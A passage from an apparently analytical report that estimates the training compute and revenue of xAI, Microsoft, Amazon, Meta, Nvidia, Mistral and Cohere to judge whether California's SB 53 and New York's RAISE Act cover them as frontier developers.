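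| Cannot be determined | Estimates on both sides of 10^26, or no useful information about a company that has enough chips | Also applies if compute is clearly above the threshold but revenue is unknown |

The status "covered as smaller" is the hardest to establish. New York doesn't register these developers, most of them are private, and an outsider has to know both their revenue and who controls them. A company that has clearly trained a frontier model is a frontier developer whatever its revenue, so if its revenue is unknown, only the extent of its duties is uncertain.

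The third verdict includes "probably" because public evidence can't rule out an unannounced model. The verdict is still fairly safe for a company with few chips and a published model at a thirtieth of the threshold, but much less so for one that has just rented a very large data centre.

Both laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so proof that a company passed 10^26 operations in 2025 remains useful in 2027, but revenue has to be checked again every January. A judgment that a company is "probably not covered" can become wrong at any time if the company begins a large enough training run.

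## xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia

All five companies have revenue far above $500 million, so none can be a smaller frontier developer. Each owes either all the duties or none, depending on whether it meets the compute test for a frontier developer. Public evidence is enough to tell whether xAI does. For the other four, the available figures mostly describe models from 2024 and 2025, which appear to fall below the threshold, but companies this rich could have trained much larger models since.

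If a company reveals how many active parameters a model has, the standard formula gives the number of training tokens that would take it to 10^26 operations:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 833 trillion |
| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 300 billion | 56 trillion |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion |

Developers that publish token counts for large language models have typically reported between 10 trillion and 40 trillion. A model with fewer than 100 billion active parameters therefore almost certainly stayed below the threshold in pre-training, however many parameters it has in total. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts, but it would have to be several times the pre-training compute for such a model to reach the threshold.

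### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop Grok, a chatbot that also runs inside the social network X. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI recorded above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's central estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26, and it puts the previous version, Grok 2, at 3.0 × 10^25.

xAI itself has given outsiders little to check this against. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the company scored zero for disclosing its training compute, the length of the training run and the hardware behind it. The closest the assessors came to a figure was a line in the Grok 3 announcement. xAI wrote that it had trained the model on its Colossus cluster "with 10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models".

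That line could describe the training run or only the size of the cluster. If it describes the run, it supports Epoch AI's conclusion, because ten times the estimate for Grok 2 is 3 × 10^26 operations and ten times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^26. On that reading, Grok 3 could be below the threshold only if the earlier models had each taken less than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took twice that much in 2023.

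xAI's hardware is also consistent with Grok 3 having passed 10^26 operations. Stanford CRFM noted that Colossus had 200,000 chips by May 2025, though xAI had not specified how many of them trained Grok 3. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, all 200,000 would pass 10^26 operations in about two weeks, and 50,000 would take about two months.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that would be 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's total of about 5 × 10^26 implies that the chips ran more efficiently or did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if utilisation were below about 11%.

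The two estimates are linked because Epoch AI worked out the hours for Grok 4 from what it knew about Grok 3, plus assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague". If the Grok 3 figure is too high, the Grok 4 figure probably is too. But the Grok 3 figure would have to be more than 4.6 times too high to change the answer, and Epoch AI's range for its most certain estimates is a factor of three either way.

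xAI may soon release a larger model. According to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, xAI has confirmed that it is training Grok 5, and Musk has described a target of about 6 trillion parameters. The release was planned for before the end of 2026. The next expansion of the Colossus II data centres would add at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which could together perform 10^26 operations in under a week.

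Grok 5 won't change xAI's status, but xAI will have to publish a new transparency report when it releases the model. If California raised the threshold to 10^27, xAI's coverage could depend on Grok 5, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 would both fall below the new threshold.

#### Revenue and the tie to SpaceX

xAI has reorganised repeatedly. It absorbed X in March 2025, as Social Media Today recounts. On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it had bought xAI, according to O'Brien (2026). Musk then wrote in May that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, a name for SpaceX's AI products, as China Daily (2026) reported.

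SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, more than six times the threshold, and the whole group had $18.7 billion. These figures come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The AI segment's operating loss of $6.4 billion doesn't matter here because the threshold is based on gross revenue.

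The $3.2 billion includes revenue from X and from selling computing power as well as from Grok, so it doesn't show whether Grok alone earned $500 million. Both laws count all of a developer's revenue together with its affiliates', so Grok doesn't have to reach that amount alone. X became part of xAI in March 2025, and before that the two companies were affiliates because Musk controlled both.

Revenue from SpaceX's rockets and satellites probably counts too, even for the months before SpaceX bought xAI. The purchase took place in 2026, but SpaceX included the AI segment in its group revenue for 2025. Under American accounting rules, a company normally restates an earlier year this way only if the same party already controlled both companies, which would also make them affiliates. Counting affiliates' revenue therefore puts xAI in the large tier by a wide margin, though revenue from xAI and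 X would be enough without SpaceX's.

When the RAISE Act takes effect, New York will apply its revenue threshold for large developers to 2026 revenue. The AI segment took in $818 million in the first three months of that year, which is already enough for xAI to meet the threshold.

The reorganisation makes it less clear which company owes the duties. If SpaceX merges xAI into itself, the merged company would normally inherit xAI's obligations. If SpaceX took over only the finished models, it could argue that it had not trained them, but that argument would fail once SpaceX began a large enough training run of its own. xAI LLC still existed as a legal entity on 30 June 2026, when it issued the company's safety framework.

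SpaceX also lets Anthropic use Colossus 1, the original data centre. This doesn't make SpaceX the developer of Anthropic's models, because renting out chips doesn't count as training a model.

#### What xAI and SpaceX have said about the laws

xAI (2025) published a framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. Near the top, the company wrote: "This FAIF complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". (FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.) It copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote and said that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

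xAI probably believed SB 53 applied to it, although it did not call itself a large frontier developer. The law requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework or provide an anonymous reporting channel, and xAI addressed both just before the deadline.

xAI (2026) replaced that document with a version effective from 30 June 2026, which mentions neither SB 53 nor California. The new version takes its main risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On incidents, xAI promises to give the authorities a report when "applicable laws and regulations" require one.

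The June version of xAI's framework gives no sign that xAI considers itself covered in California, so the older version is worth keeping. The omission doesn't change the conclusion about xAI's coverage, because SB 53 doesn't require a framework to name the law, and deleting a sentence doesn't remove xAI from the law's scope. xAI may simply have rewritten the document to organise it around European rules.

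SpaceX's share prospectus lists both state laws among examples of AI regulation that could raise its costs. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises the original May filing as a warning that xAI "particularly" faces risk from these laws. The June amendment only lists them in brackets and does not state that either law covers SpaceX.

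The prospectus also calls Grok a "frontier model", but that doesn't establish that Grok meets the laws' definition. SpaceX's glossary defines the term as a leading-edge large language model designed for rigorous reasoning, with no mention of compute, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could meet it.

#### The verdict for xAI

xAI's large data centres are in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, so it may do little or none of its heaviest training in California or New York. Both laws still apply to xAI because people in both states can use Grok. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features worldwide in March 2026. xAI has also had its head office in Palo Alto, which strengthens its connection with California.

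xAI is covered as a large frontier developer under SB 53 and will be under the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Only proof that every model it has trained, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and the unfinished Grok 5, stays below 10^26 operations would change that verdict. Such proof is very unlikely to emerge.

### Microsoft

Microsoft reported revenue of about $282 billion in the financial year ending June 2025. Whether it is a frontier developer depends on the models it trains itself, not on its stake in OpenAI or its hosting of OpenAI's models.

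One of these is MAI-1-preview, a mixture-of-experts language model that the company's Microsoft AI division announced in August 2025. Microsoft said that it had trained the model on about 15,000 H100 chips, but the announcement didn't give the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, the total would be:

| Length of run | Mostly 16-bit numbers | Mostly 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
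| 60 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 4.7 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Only the longest run in 8-bit arithmetic crosses the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would need more than six months to reach it. MAI-1-preview was therefore probably not a frontier model, though the chip count alone can't rule it out.

Microsoft's earlier models were much smaller. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched Microsoft's recent releases exhaustively, because the company was one of seven that clearly had enough hardware for very large runs. None of the 33 models that Epoch AI believed had reached even 10^25 operations was Microsoft's. This is fairly good evidence that no Microsoft model before MAI-1-preview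 reached the threshold, but it provides no evidence about later models.

Microsoft's own models may have been small because of its contract with OpenAI. The earlier agreement barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has said that this restriction included a limit on the size of the models Microsoft could train.

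A new agreement in October 2025 lifted the ban. Compute limits still applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build such a system, but the companies said these were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Training Grok 4 had taken about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the limits probably left Microsoft plenty of room to pass 10^26.

Microsoft also had the chips. When it announced MAI-1-preview, it said a cluster of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips was already running. However, Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and Microsoft rents much of its capacity to customers.

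Microsoft could also become a frontier developer by further training OpenAI's models, depending on whether the compute OpenAI used to train them counts toward Microsoft's total. Microsoft's software platform, GitHub, has offered programmers a model called Raptor mini, which it described as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-5 mini, and the amount may be well below 10^26 operations.

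On the more convincing reading of the laws, only Microsoft's own compute counts, so this kind of fine-tuning probably doesn't make the company subject to them. But Microsoft is one of the companies with the most to lose if New York's regulator also counts the compute used to train the original model.

Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. It did so to keep a promise it made at the Seoul summit, so the document isn't evidence of whether the state laws cover the company. A statement from Microsoft that it publishes its current framework as a large frontier developer would be much better evidence than any of the compute figures above.

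The compute evidence is not enough to determine whether Microsoft is covered. MAI-1-preview alone probably leaves the company outside both laws, but a single later training run could have made it subject to all their duties. The total compute used to train its largest model since August 2025, including any run still in progress, is the information most likely to settle the question.

### Amazon

Amazon had sales of about $717 billion in 2025. Its own models have included the Titan and Nova families and, since December 2026, Ergo.

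The best evidence of Amazon's training compute is for an old model. James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, said in a January 2024 talk that the company had trained a 200-billion-parameter Titan model on 4 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. He also said the run used 13,760 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 48 days. That is consistent with the estimate if the chips ran at about 27% of their top speed, which is plausible.

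Amazon began to replace Titan with Nova in December 2024. It added Nova Premier, the family's most capable model at the time, in April 2025 and a second generation in December 2025. The launch announcements didn't include the parameter and token counts needed for the formula.

Epoch AI listed no Amazon model above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, but this is weaker evidence than it is for Microsoft, because Amazon was not among the seven companies whose releases Epoch AI reviewed exhaustively. Epoch AI examined other developers only briefly, or found their models through public test scores. It also couldn't confidently rule out 22 other models, though it believed they were below 10^25. Even an Amazon model that narrowly exceeded 10^25 would have been far below the threshold in the state laws.

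Whether Ergo reached the threshold likewise depends on its number of active parameters and training tokens. It could not plausibly have done so in pre-training with 50 billion active parameters, but it might have with 400 billion.

Amazon has access to enough chips. In October 2025 it announced that its Project Rainier cluster was running with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. But Amazon built the cluster for Anthropic, and the models Anthropic trains there count as Anthropic's.

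Amazon's safety documents also predate the laws. It published a Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025 and an assessment of Nova Premier's critical risks under that framework in July 2025. Both resemble what a large frontier developer must now publish. Amazon could settle whether SB 53 covers it by stating that it now publishes them as a large frontier developer under that law.

Amazon's status cannot be determined either. Titan was clearly too small, but much of the evidence needed to assess the Nova models and Ergo is missing. Token and parameter counts for Ergo and the largest Nova model would help in estimating their training compute. If both used far less than 10^26 operations, Amazon would probably not be covered, unless it had a larger model in training.

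### Meta

Meta had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, it has published enough detail about several large models for outsiders to calculate their compute.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, all of them active, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published. The model would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

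Llama 4 Behemoth came closer to the threshold. Meta previewed it in April 2025, while it was still in training, with 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens. From those figures, Epoch AI's preliminary estimate is 5.2 × 10^25 operations. At the same size, Behemoth would have needed about 58 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Meta also reported that it was training Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that speed the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 93 days. More than half a year before SB 53 took effect, Meta therefore had a cluster that could train a frontier model in one run.

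Meta then reorganised its AI research into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta said that its new methods could produce a model as capable as Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller relative of Behemoth, with less than a tenth of the compute. This efficiency gain doesn't show how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark, because a developer can use better methods to save money or to build a more capable model for the same money.

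Meta's resources suggest that its training compute was not far below the threshold. Epoch AI counts Meta's AI lab and xAI among the five frontier developers with the most computing resources. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-term assets in 2025. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 0.2% of that at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

More detailed evidence may come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which announced estimates of how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and running models. But even a good estimate of a company's total training compute would not show how it was divided between models.

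Meta is more likely than not covered as a large frontier developer, but the compute evidence doesn't prove it, so this report classes its status as undetermined. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, too early to show how the company regards SB 53. A figure for the total training compute of Muse Spark or a later Muse model could settle the question, as could an explicit statement in a newer framework.

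### Nvidia

Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year ending in January 2026. Most of it came from selling chips, which doesn't make a company a developer. But Nvidia trains its own models, called Nemotron, partly to show customers what its hardware and software can do.

Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia described Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family it announced in December 2025, as having about 500 billion parameters, of which up to 50 billion are active for each token. If Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens, pre-training would take 7.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as the older model. Nemotron 3 Ultra would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

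Nvidia has also built models from Meta's, including Llama Nemotron Ultra (2025), which it made by compressing Llama 3.1 405B and training the result further. The dispute over fine-tuning makes little difference here. Even if Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 operations count toward Nvidia's total, Nvidia would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25 to cross the threshold, more than the original training took.

A joint project could bring Nvidia under both laws. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a coalition of AI companies to develop open models, starting with a base model that Nvidia would build with the French company Mistral. If training that model took more than 10^26 operations, Nvidia could not easily avoid coverage by pointing to Mistral's share of the work. New York's definition of a person includes groups acting in concert, and California could argue that each partner had trained the model.

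On this evidence, Nvidia is probably not covered by either law. This is less certain than it would be for a company with few chips, because Nvidia can train at almost any scale it chooses. A published training total above 10^26 operations for the joint model or a later Nemotron model would be enough to establish that Nvidia is a large frontier developer. Nvidia has published a risk assessment framework for its frontier models, but it first did so before SB 53 existed.

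### The five compared

If Microsoft, Amazon or Meta appears on New York's register, that will settle whether it is covered. Absence will also be more informative for these companies than for most, because all five exceed the revenue threshold and make AI models available to people in New York.

The RAISE Act conclusions below apply from 1 January 2027, if the facts don't change before then. Revenue figures are for 2025 or the nearest financial year.

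| Company | Main model considered | Compute evidence | Revenue | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok 4 | Outside estimate of about 5 × 10^26; Grok 3 estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 | $3.2 billion for the AI segment; $18.7 billion for the group | Covered as large | Covered as large |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview | About 15,000 H100s for an unstated time; probably below 10^26 | About $282 billion | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
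| Amazon | Nova Premier and Ergo | No total established; an older Titan model took about 4.8 × 10^24 | About $717 billion | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth and Muse Spark | Preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 for Behemoth; no total established for Muse Spark | About $201 billion | Cannot be determined, but more likely covered than not | Cannot be determined, but more likely covered than not |
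| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B and Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.8 × 10^25 for the first; probably less for the second | About $216 billion | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

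## Mistral and Cohere

Published evidence suggests that neither state law covers Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, or Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, although both often appear on lists of "frontier AI companies" and some summaries of the laws treat them as plainly covered. Training Mistral's largest model seems to have taken well under half of 10^26 operations, Cohere's known models probably took even fewer, and each company's 2025 revenue was almost certainly below $500 million. Both raised a great deal of money in autumn 2026, so the answer for 2027 could differ.

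### How much compute Mistral Large 4 took

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights later that month. Mistral gives its size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At that active size, the standard formula puts the crossing point at about 340 trillion training tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

Pre-training Large 4 on the usual 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens would take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Large 4 also handles images, which count once the developer has turned them into tokens, so its token total could be higher than a text model's. To cross the threshold, that total would still have to be more than eight times the top of the usual range. Even if the law counts recomputation and Mistral repeated the whole forward calculation, the number of tokens needed would fall only to about 255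 trillion.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, and training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The number of GPUs is somewhat uncertain, because *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) takes the 3,800 to be combined chips with two GPUs each, which would make 7,600 GPUs. Mistral's own wording, "3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs", fits the lower number better.

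Each Blackwell GPU has a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. At 40% utilisation, 60 days of training would come to:

| GPUs | Arithmetic | Operations | Training tokens needed to use them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 trillion |
| 3,800 | 8-bit | 3.9 × 10^25 | 134 trillion |
| 7,600 | 16-bit | 3.9 × 10^25 | 134 trillion |
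| 7,600 | 8-bit | 7.9 × 10^25 | 268 trillion |

None of these four estimates reaches the threshold, and the token counts in the last column suggest that all of them are too high. This is probably because they assume the chips ran closer to their top speed than they did. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently because the chips spend so much time passing data between experts. DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips to pre-train V3, which works out at about 17% of the chips' top 8-bit speed. At 17%, 3,800 GPUs using 8-bit numbers would perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 60 days.

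Blackwell GPUs can also compute with 4-bit numbers, which would double the 8-bit figures and raise the 7,600-GPU case to 1.6 × 10^26 operations. That would have required more than 500 trillion training tokens, so this case is implausible. A 4-bit version of a model is not evidence that the model was trained in 4-bit. NVIDIA made the 4-bit version of Mistral's previous model, Large 3, by compressing the weights after training.

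Reinforcement learning adds too little computation to close the gap. According to Deutscher, Large 4's practice attempts, or rollouts, produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating the tokens takes 3.2 × 10^21 operations a day, and training on 16 billion of them takes another 4.7 × 10^21. Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights. At the same daily rate, that adds about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the 2 × 10^25 in the table's first row, so the argument over whether rollouts count makes no difference here. Mistral may have sped up the process in those weeks, but at the reported rate, adding the missing 8 × 10^25 operations would take about 28 years.

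Combining the two methods gives a probable range of 6 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 operations for training Large 4, with a reasonable central guess of about 1.5 × 10^25. Mistral trained the model from scratch, so no compute from an earlier model needs to be added. A total in that range may well exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but would be far below the American one.

Large 3, from December 2025, was further from the threshold. Franzen reports that it has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It would have needed about 407 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so at 40% utilisation those chips would take more than two and a half years to reach that total in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 16 months in 8-bit.

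Epoch AI's list of the largest models predates both Large 3 and Large 4. It included no Mistral or Cohere model above 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI did not exhaustively review either company's releases.

### What would take Mistral over the threshold

Mistral will soon have enough hardware to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs near Paris. At 40% utilisation, these GPUs would pass that total in about 84 days using 16-bit numbers, or 42 days using 8-bit ones.

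The chips alone wouldn't make Mistral's next model a frontier model. A model with 49 billion active parameters would still need 340 trillion training tokens to qualify, and Mistral would probably run out of useful text first. The next model would need many more active parameters. One with 5 trillion total parameters and the same proportion active would use about 245 billion per token and qualify at 68 trillion training tokens, which is high but conceivable. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models were coming.

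Mistral plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4, and each model's total will include the computation used to train Large 4. If Large 4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, a successor would need another 8 × 10^25, four times as much, to reach 10^26. The base model that Mistral is to build with Nvidia could reach that level sooner, since Nvidia has far more computing power to contribute.

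### Mistral's revenue and owners

Figures for Mistral's business include contract values and funding, which are not the same as annual revenue. Sun (2025) reported contracts with corporate clients worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a contract can last for years. A $300 million contract over three years would add about $100 million to each year's revenue. Mistral also raised €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation above €21 billion.

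Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company's revenue run rate had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Unless sales peaked and then fell during 2025, revenue for that year must have been below $400 million. It was about $200 million if monthly sales rose by equal amounts, and less if most of the growth came late in the year. On those figures, Mistral would have been a smaller frontier developer throughout 2026 if it had trained a frontier model.

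For 2027, both laws will use revenue from 2026. Mistral's run rate was $400 million in January 2026. If it grows steadily, it would need to reach only about $600 million by December for Mistral to take in $500 million over the year. That is far less growth than the twentyfold increase of the year before. Mistral would therefore probably be a large frontier developer if it crossed the compute threshold in 2027, though only its 2026 accounts can confirm that its revenue was high enough.

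Exchange rates could matter if total revenue is close to the threshold, which is in dollars. Mistral earns much of its revenue in euros, and neither law's definition specifies how to convert it. Revenue of €450 million is about $482 million at $1.07 to the euro and $518 million at $1.15. An average rate for the year seems the natural choice, because the company earned the money over the whole year.

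The affiliate rule probably adds nothing. Mistral's largest outside investor has been ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment with sales in the tens of billions of euros. ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for a stake of about 11%, far too little to direct the company. But that stake would have triggered the presumption of control in New York's Insurance Law, if DIGIT borrowed that rule for the RAISE Act. Unless ASML bought more shares in the September 2026 round, new investors have since diluted its stake to somewhat below the rule's 10% threshold. Nvidia is also a minority investor in both Mistral and Cohere.

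### Cohere's models

Cohere sells its Command language models to businesses and governments, many of which run them on their own computers. Cohere therefore has a commercial reason to keep its models fairly small, since a bank that has to buy the hardware won't want a model that needs hundreds of chips.

Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters, all of them active. It would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Pre-training would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 operations with 20 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10^25 with 40 trillion. Although Command A is about a ninth of the total size of Mistral Large 4, it uses more than twice as many parameters per token, so training the two could have taken similar amounts of compute.

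This is weaker evidence about Cohere than the Large 4 figures are about Mistral, because Command A is much older. But a later Command model would need far more training compute to cross the 10^26-operation threshold. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, which would have been a remarkably large sum for Cohere to spend on one run before its latest funding round.

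Money is now less of an obstacle for Cohere. Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of that round on 29 October. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that the target is C$7 billion (about $5 billion) and that Cohere plans to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Mistral's loan came to about $60,000 per GPU. At that price, $1.2 billion would buy 20,000 GPUs, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

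Cohere may be able to use its lead investor's chips instead of waiting for its own. The investor is Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. According to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, Schwarz will supply Cohere with computing power and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Training a model on a quarter of those chips would pass the threshold in under four months, even if they were no faster than H100s.

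Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says the company intends to compete at the technological forefront and will spend some of the new money on scaling up model development, according to a news-agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. This makes a frontier training run in 2027 or 2028 plausible, but it is not evidence that one has begun.

### The Aleph Alpha merger and Cohere's revenue

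In September 2026 Cohere agreed to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company keeps Cohere's name and has headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on* (Soltys, 2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung describes the deal as effectively a takeover by Cohere.

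The merger brings Cohere little closer to either threshold. According to 中财网, Aleph Alpha's revenue for 2023 was less than €1 million, and the company had moved from developing frontier models to software that helps customers use AI. Even if its revenue has since grown twentyfold, it would add only about $20 million to Cohere's total.

An investor with control would matter far more. Schwarz has annual sales well above €100 billion, so Cohere would pass the revenue threshold at once if Schwarz controlled it. Dina reports that Schwarz committed $600 million and, citing Bloomberg, that Cohere was valued at $20.5 billion before the new money. With the full $5 billion added, $600 million buys about 2.4% of the company. Schwarz would also receive some Cohere shares through the merger because it had invested in Aleph Alpha, but Aleph Alpha is by far the smaller partner. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's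 headline, Schwarz is investing "billions". Even if Schwarz had supplied the entire round, it would have bought just under 20% of Cohere.

The Canadian government would invest up to $1.14 billion for about 4.5% of Cohere. Cohere made commitments in return and plans to keep its headquarters in Canada, but neither puts the government in charge of the company.

中财网 puts Cohere's own annual recurring revenue, a run rate that covers only continuing contracts, at $240 million. CNBC had already reported that figure in February 2026, from a memo to investors, as the level Cohere reached in 2025. Cohere's booked revenue for 2025 was therefore probably well below $240 million, since recurring revenue was growing through the year.

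Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, but Dina's report gives no dollar figure. If recurring revenue was $240 million at the start of 2026 and rose by equal amounts each month, it would have to reach about $630 million at the end of September and $760 million at the end of December for Cohere to book $500 million for the year. With 165% growth, it would have been about $238 million in September 2025, leaving almost no growth for the rest of that year. That is possible but unlikely, so Cohere probably won't book $500 million in 2026.

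The revenue evidence gives these tiers for a developer that crosses 10^26 operations:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | Tier in 2026 (SB 53 only) | Tier in 2027 (both laws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Below $400 million, perhaps $100–200 million | Probably above $500 million | Smaller | Probably large |
| Cohere | Probably below $240 million | Probably below $500 million | Smaller | Probably smaller |

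If both companies started training a frontier model in spring 2027, Mistral would probably have to publish a framework and register in New York, while Cohere would have only the lighter duties, even with up to $5 billion in new funding. That might last only a year, because if Cohere's monthly sales keep growing at anything like the recent rate, its 2027 revenue will exceed $500 million and it would become a large developer in January 2028.

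### Links to California and New York

Being foreign would not necessarily exempt either company. Mistral has had an office in Palo Alto, and Cohere has had offices in San Francisco and New York. Before a model's release, those offices would be relevant to coverage only if their staff helped train a frontier model.

Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, so New York's duties for a similar training run would normally begin at release. Mistral offers the model through its own service in several regions worldwide, and New York-based Hugging Face also hosts it (merve, 2026, *Welcome Le Chonk*). Earlier Mistral models were available through cloud platforms, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. Mistral also has American users, including the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested Large 4 on its own security benchmark.

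Cohere also sells through the big American cloud companies. Its named customers include the accounting firm PwC and two Canadian banks, RBC and TD, all of which have operations in New York. These customers may not use Command in New York, but Cohere would struggle to show that nobody there does.

The staged release of Large 4 also shows how the duties would apply to a future Mistral model above the threshold. A public preview makes the model available to outsiders, so Mistral would probably owe a transparency report on the first day of the preview, before it posted the weights. Mistral could argue that the preview was mainly for evaluation, but that argument fits access for vetted security testers better than a service open to the public. The weights it posted three weeks later might need a second report if the extra training counts as a substantial modification. Mistral says the training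 raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, from 28% to 41%. That change looks large enough to count, although neither law sets a percentage.

### Why neither company is plainly covered

Much of the confusion comes from the word "frontier". Lample described Large 4 as "at the frontier of open weight models", which is a claim about its performance against other downloadable models. The laws instead use a compute threshold, and a model could lead every open-weight benchmark with a tenth of that compute.

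Mistral's and Cohere's safety commitments also don't establish whether the laws cover them. Both companies were among the 16 that made the Seoul promise in 2024, and both have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Cohere also published a framework for its frontier models in February 2025, before SB 53 became law.

Mistral is probably not covered by SB 53 now, and probably won't be covered by the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027 unless it has a much larger model in training. The true figure for Large 4 would have to be at least two and a half times the estimate to change that. Cohere is probably not covered either, but this is less certain because the best figures for its models date from early 2025. The most useful new information would be the active parameter count of Mistral's next model and the parameter and token counts of Cohere's largest current model, which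 would be more informative than anything in Cohere's funding announcements.

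## Start-ups, Chinese developers and firms that build on open models

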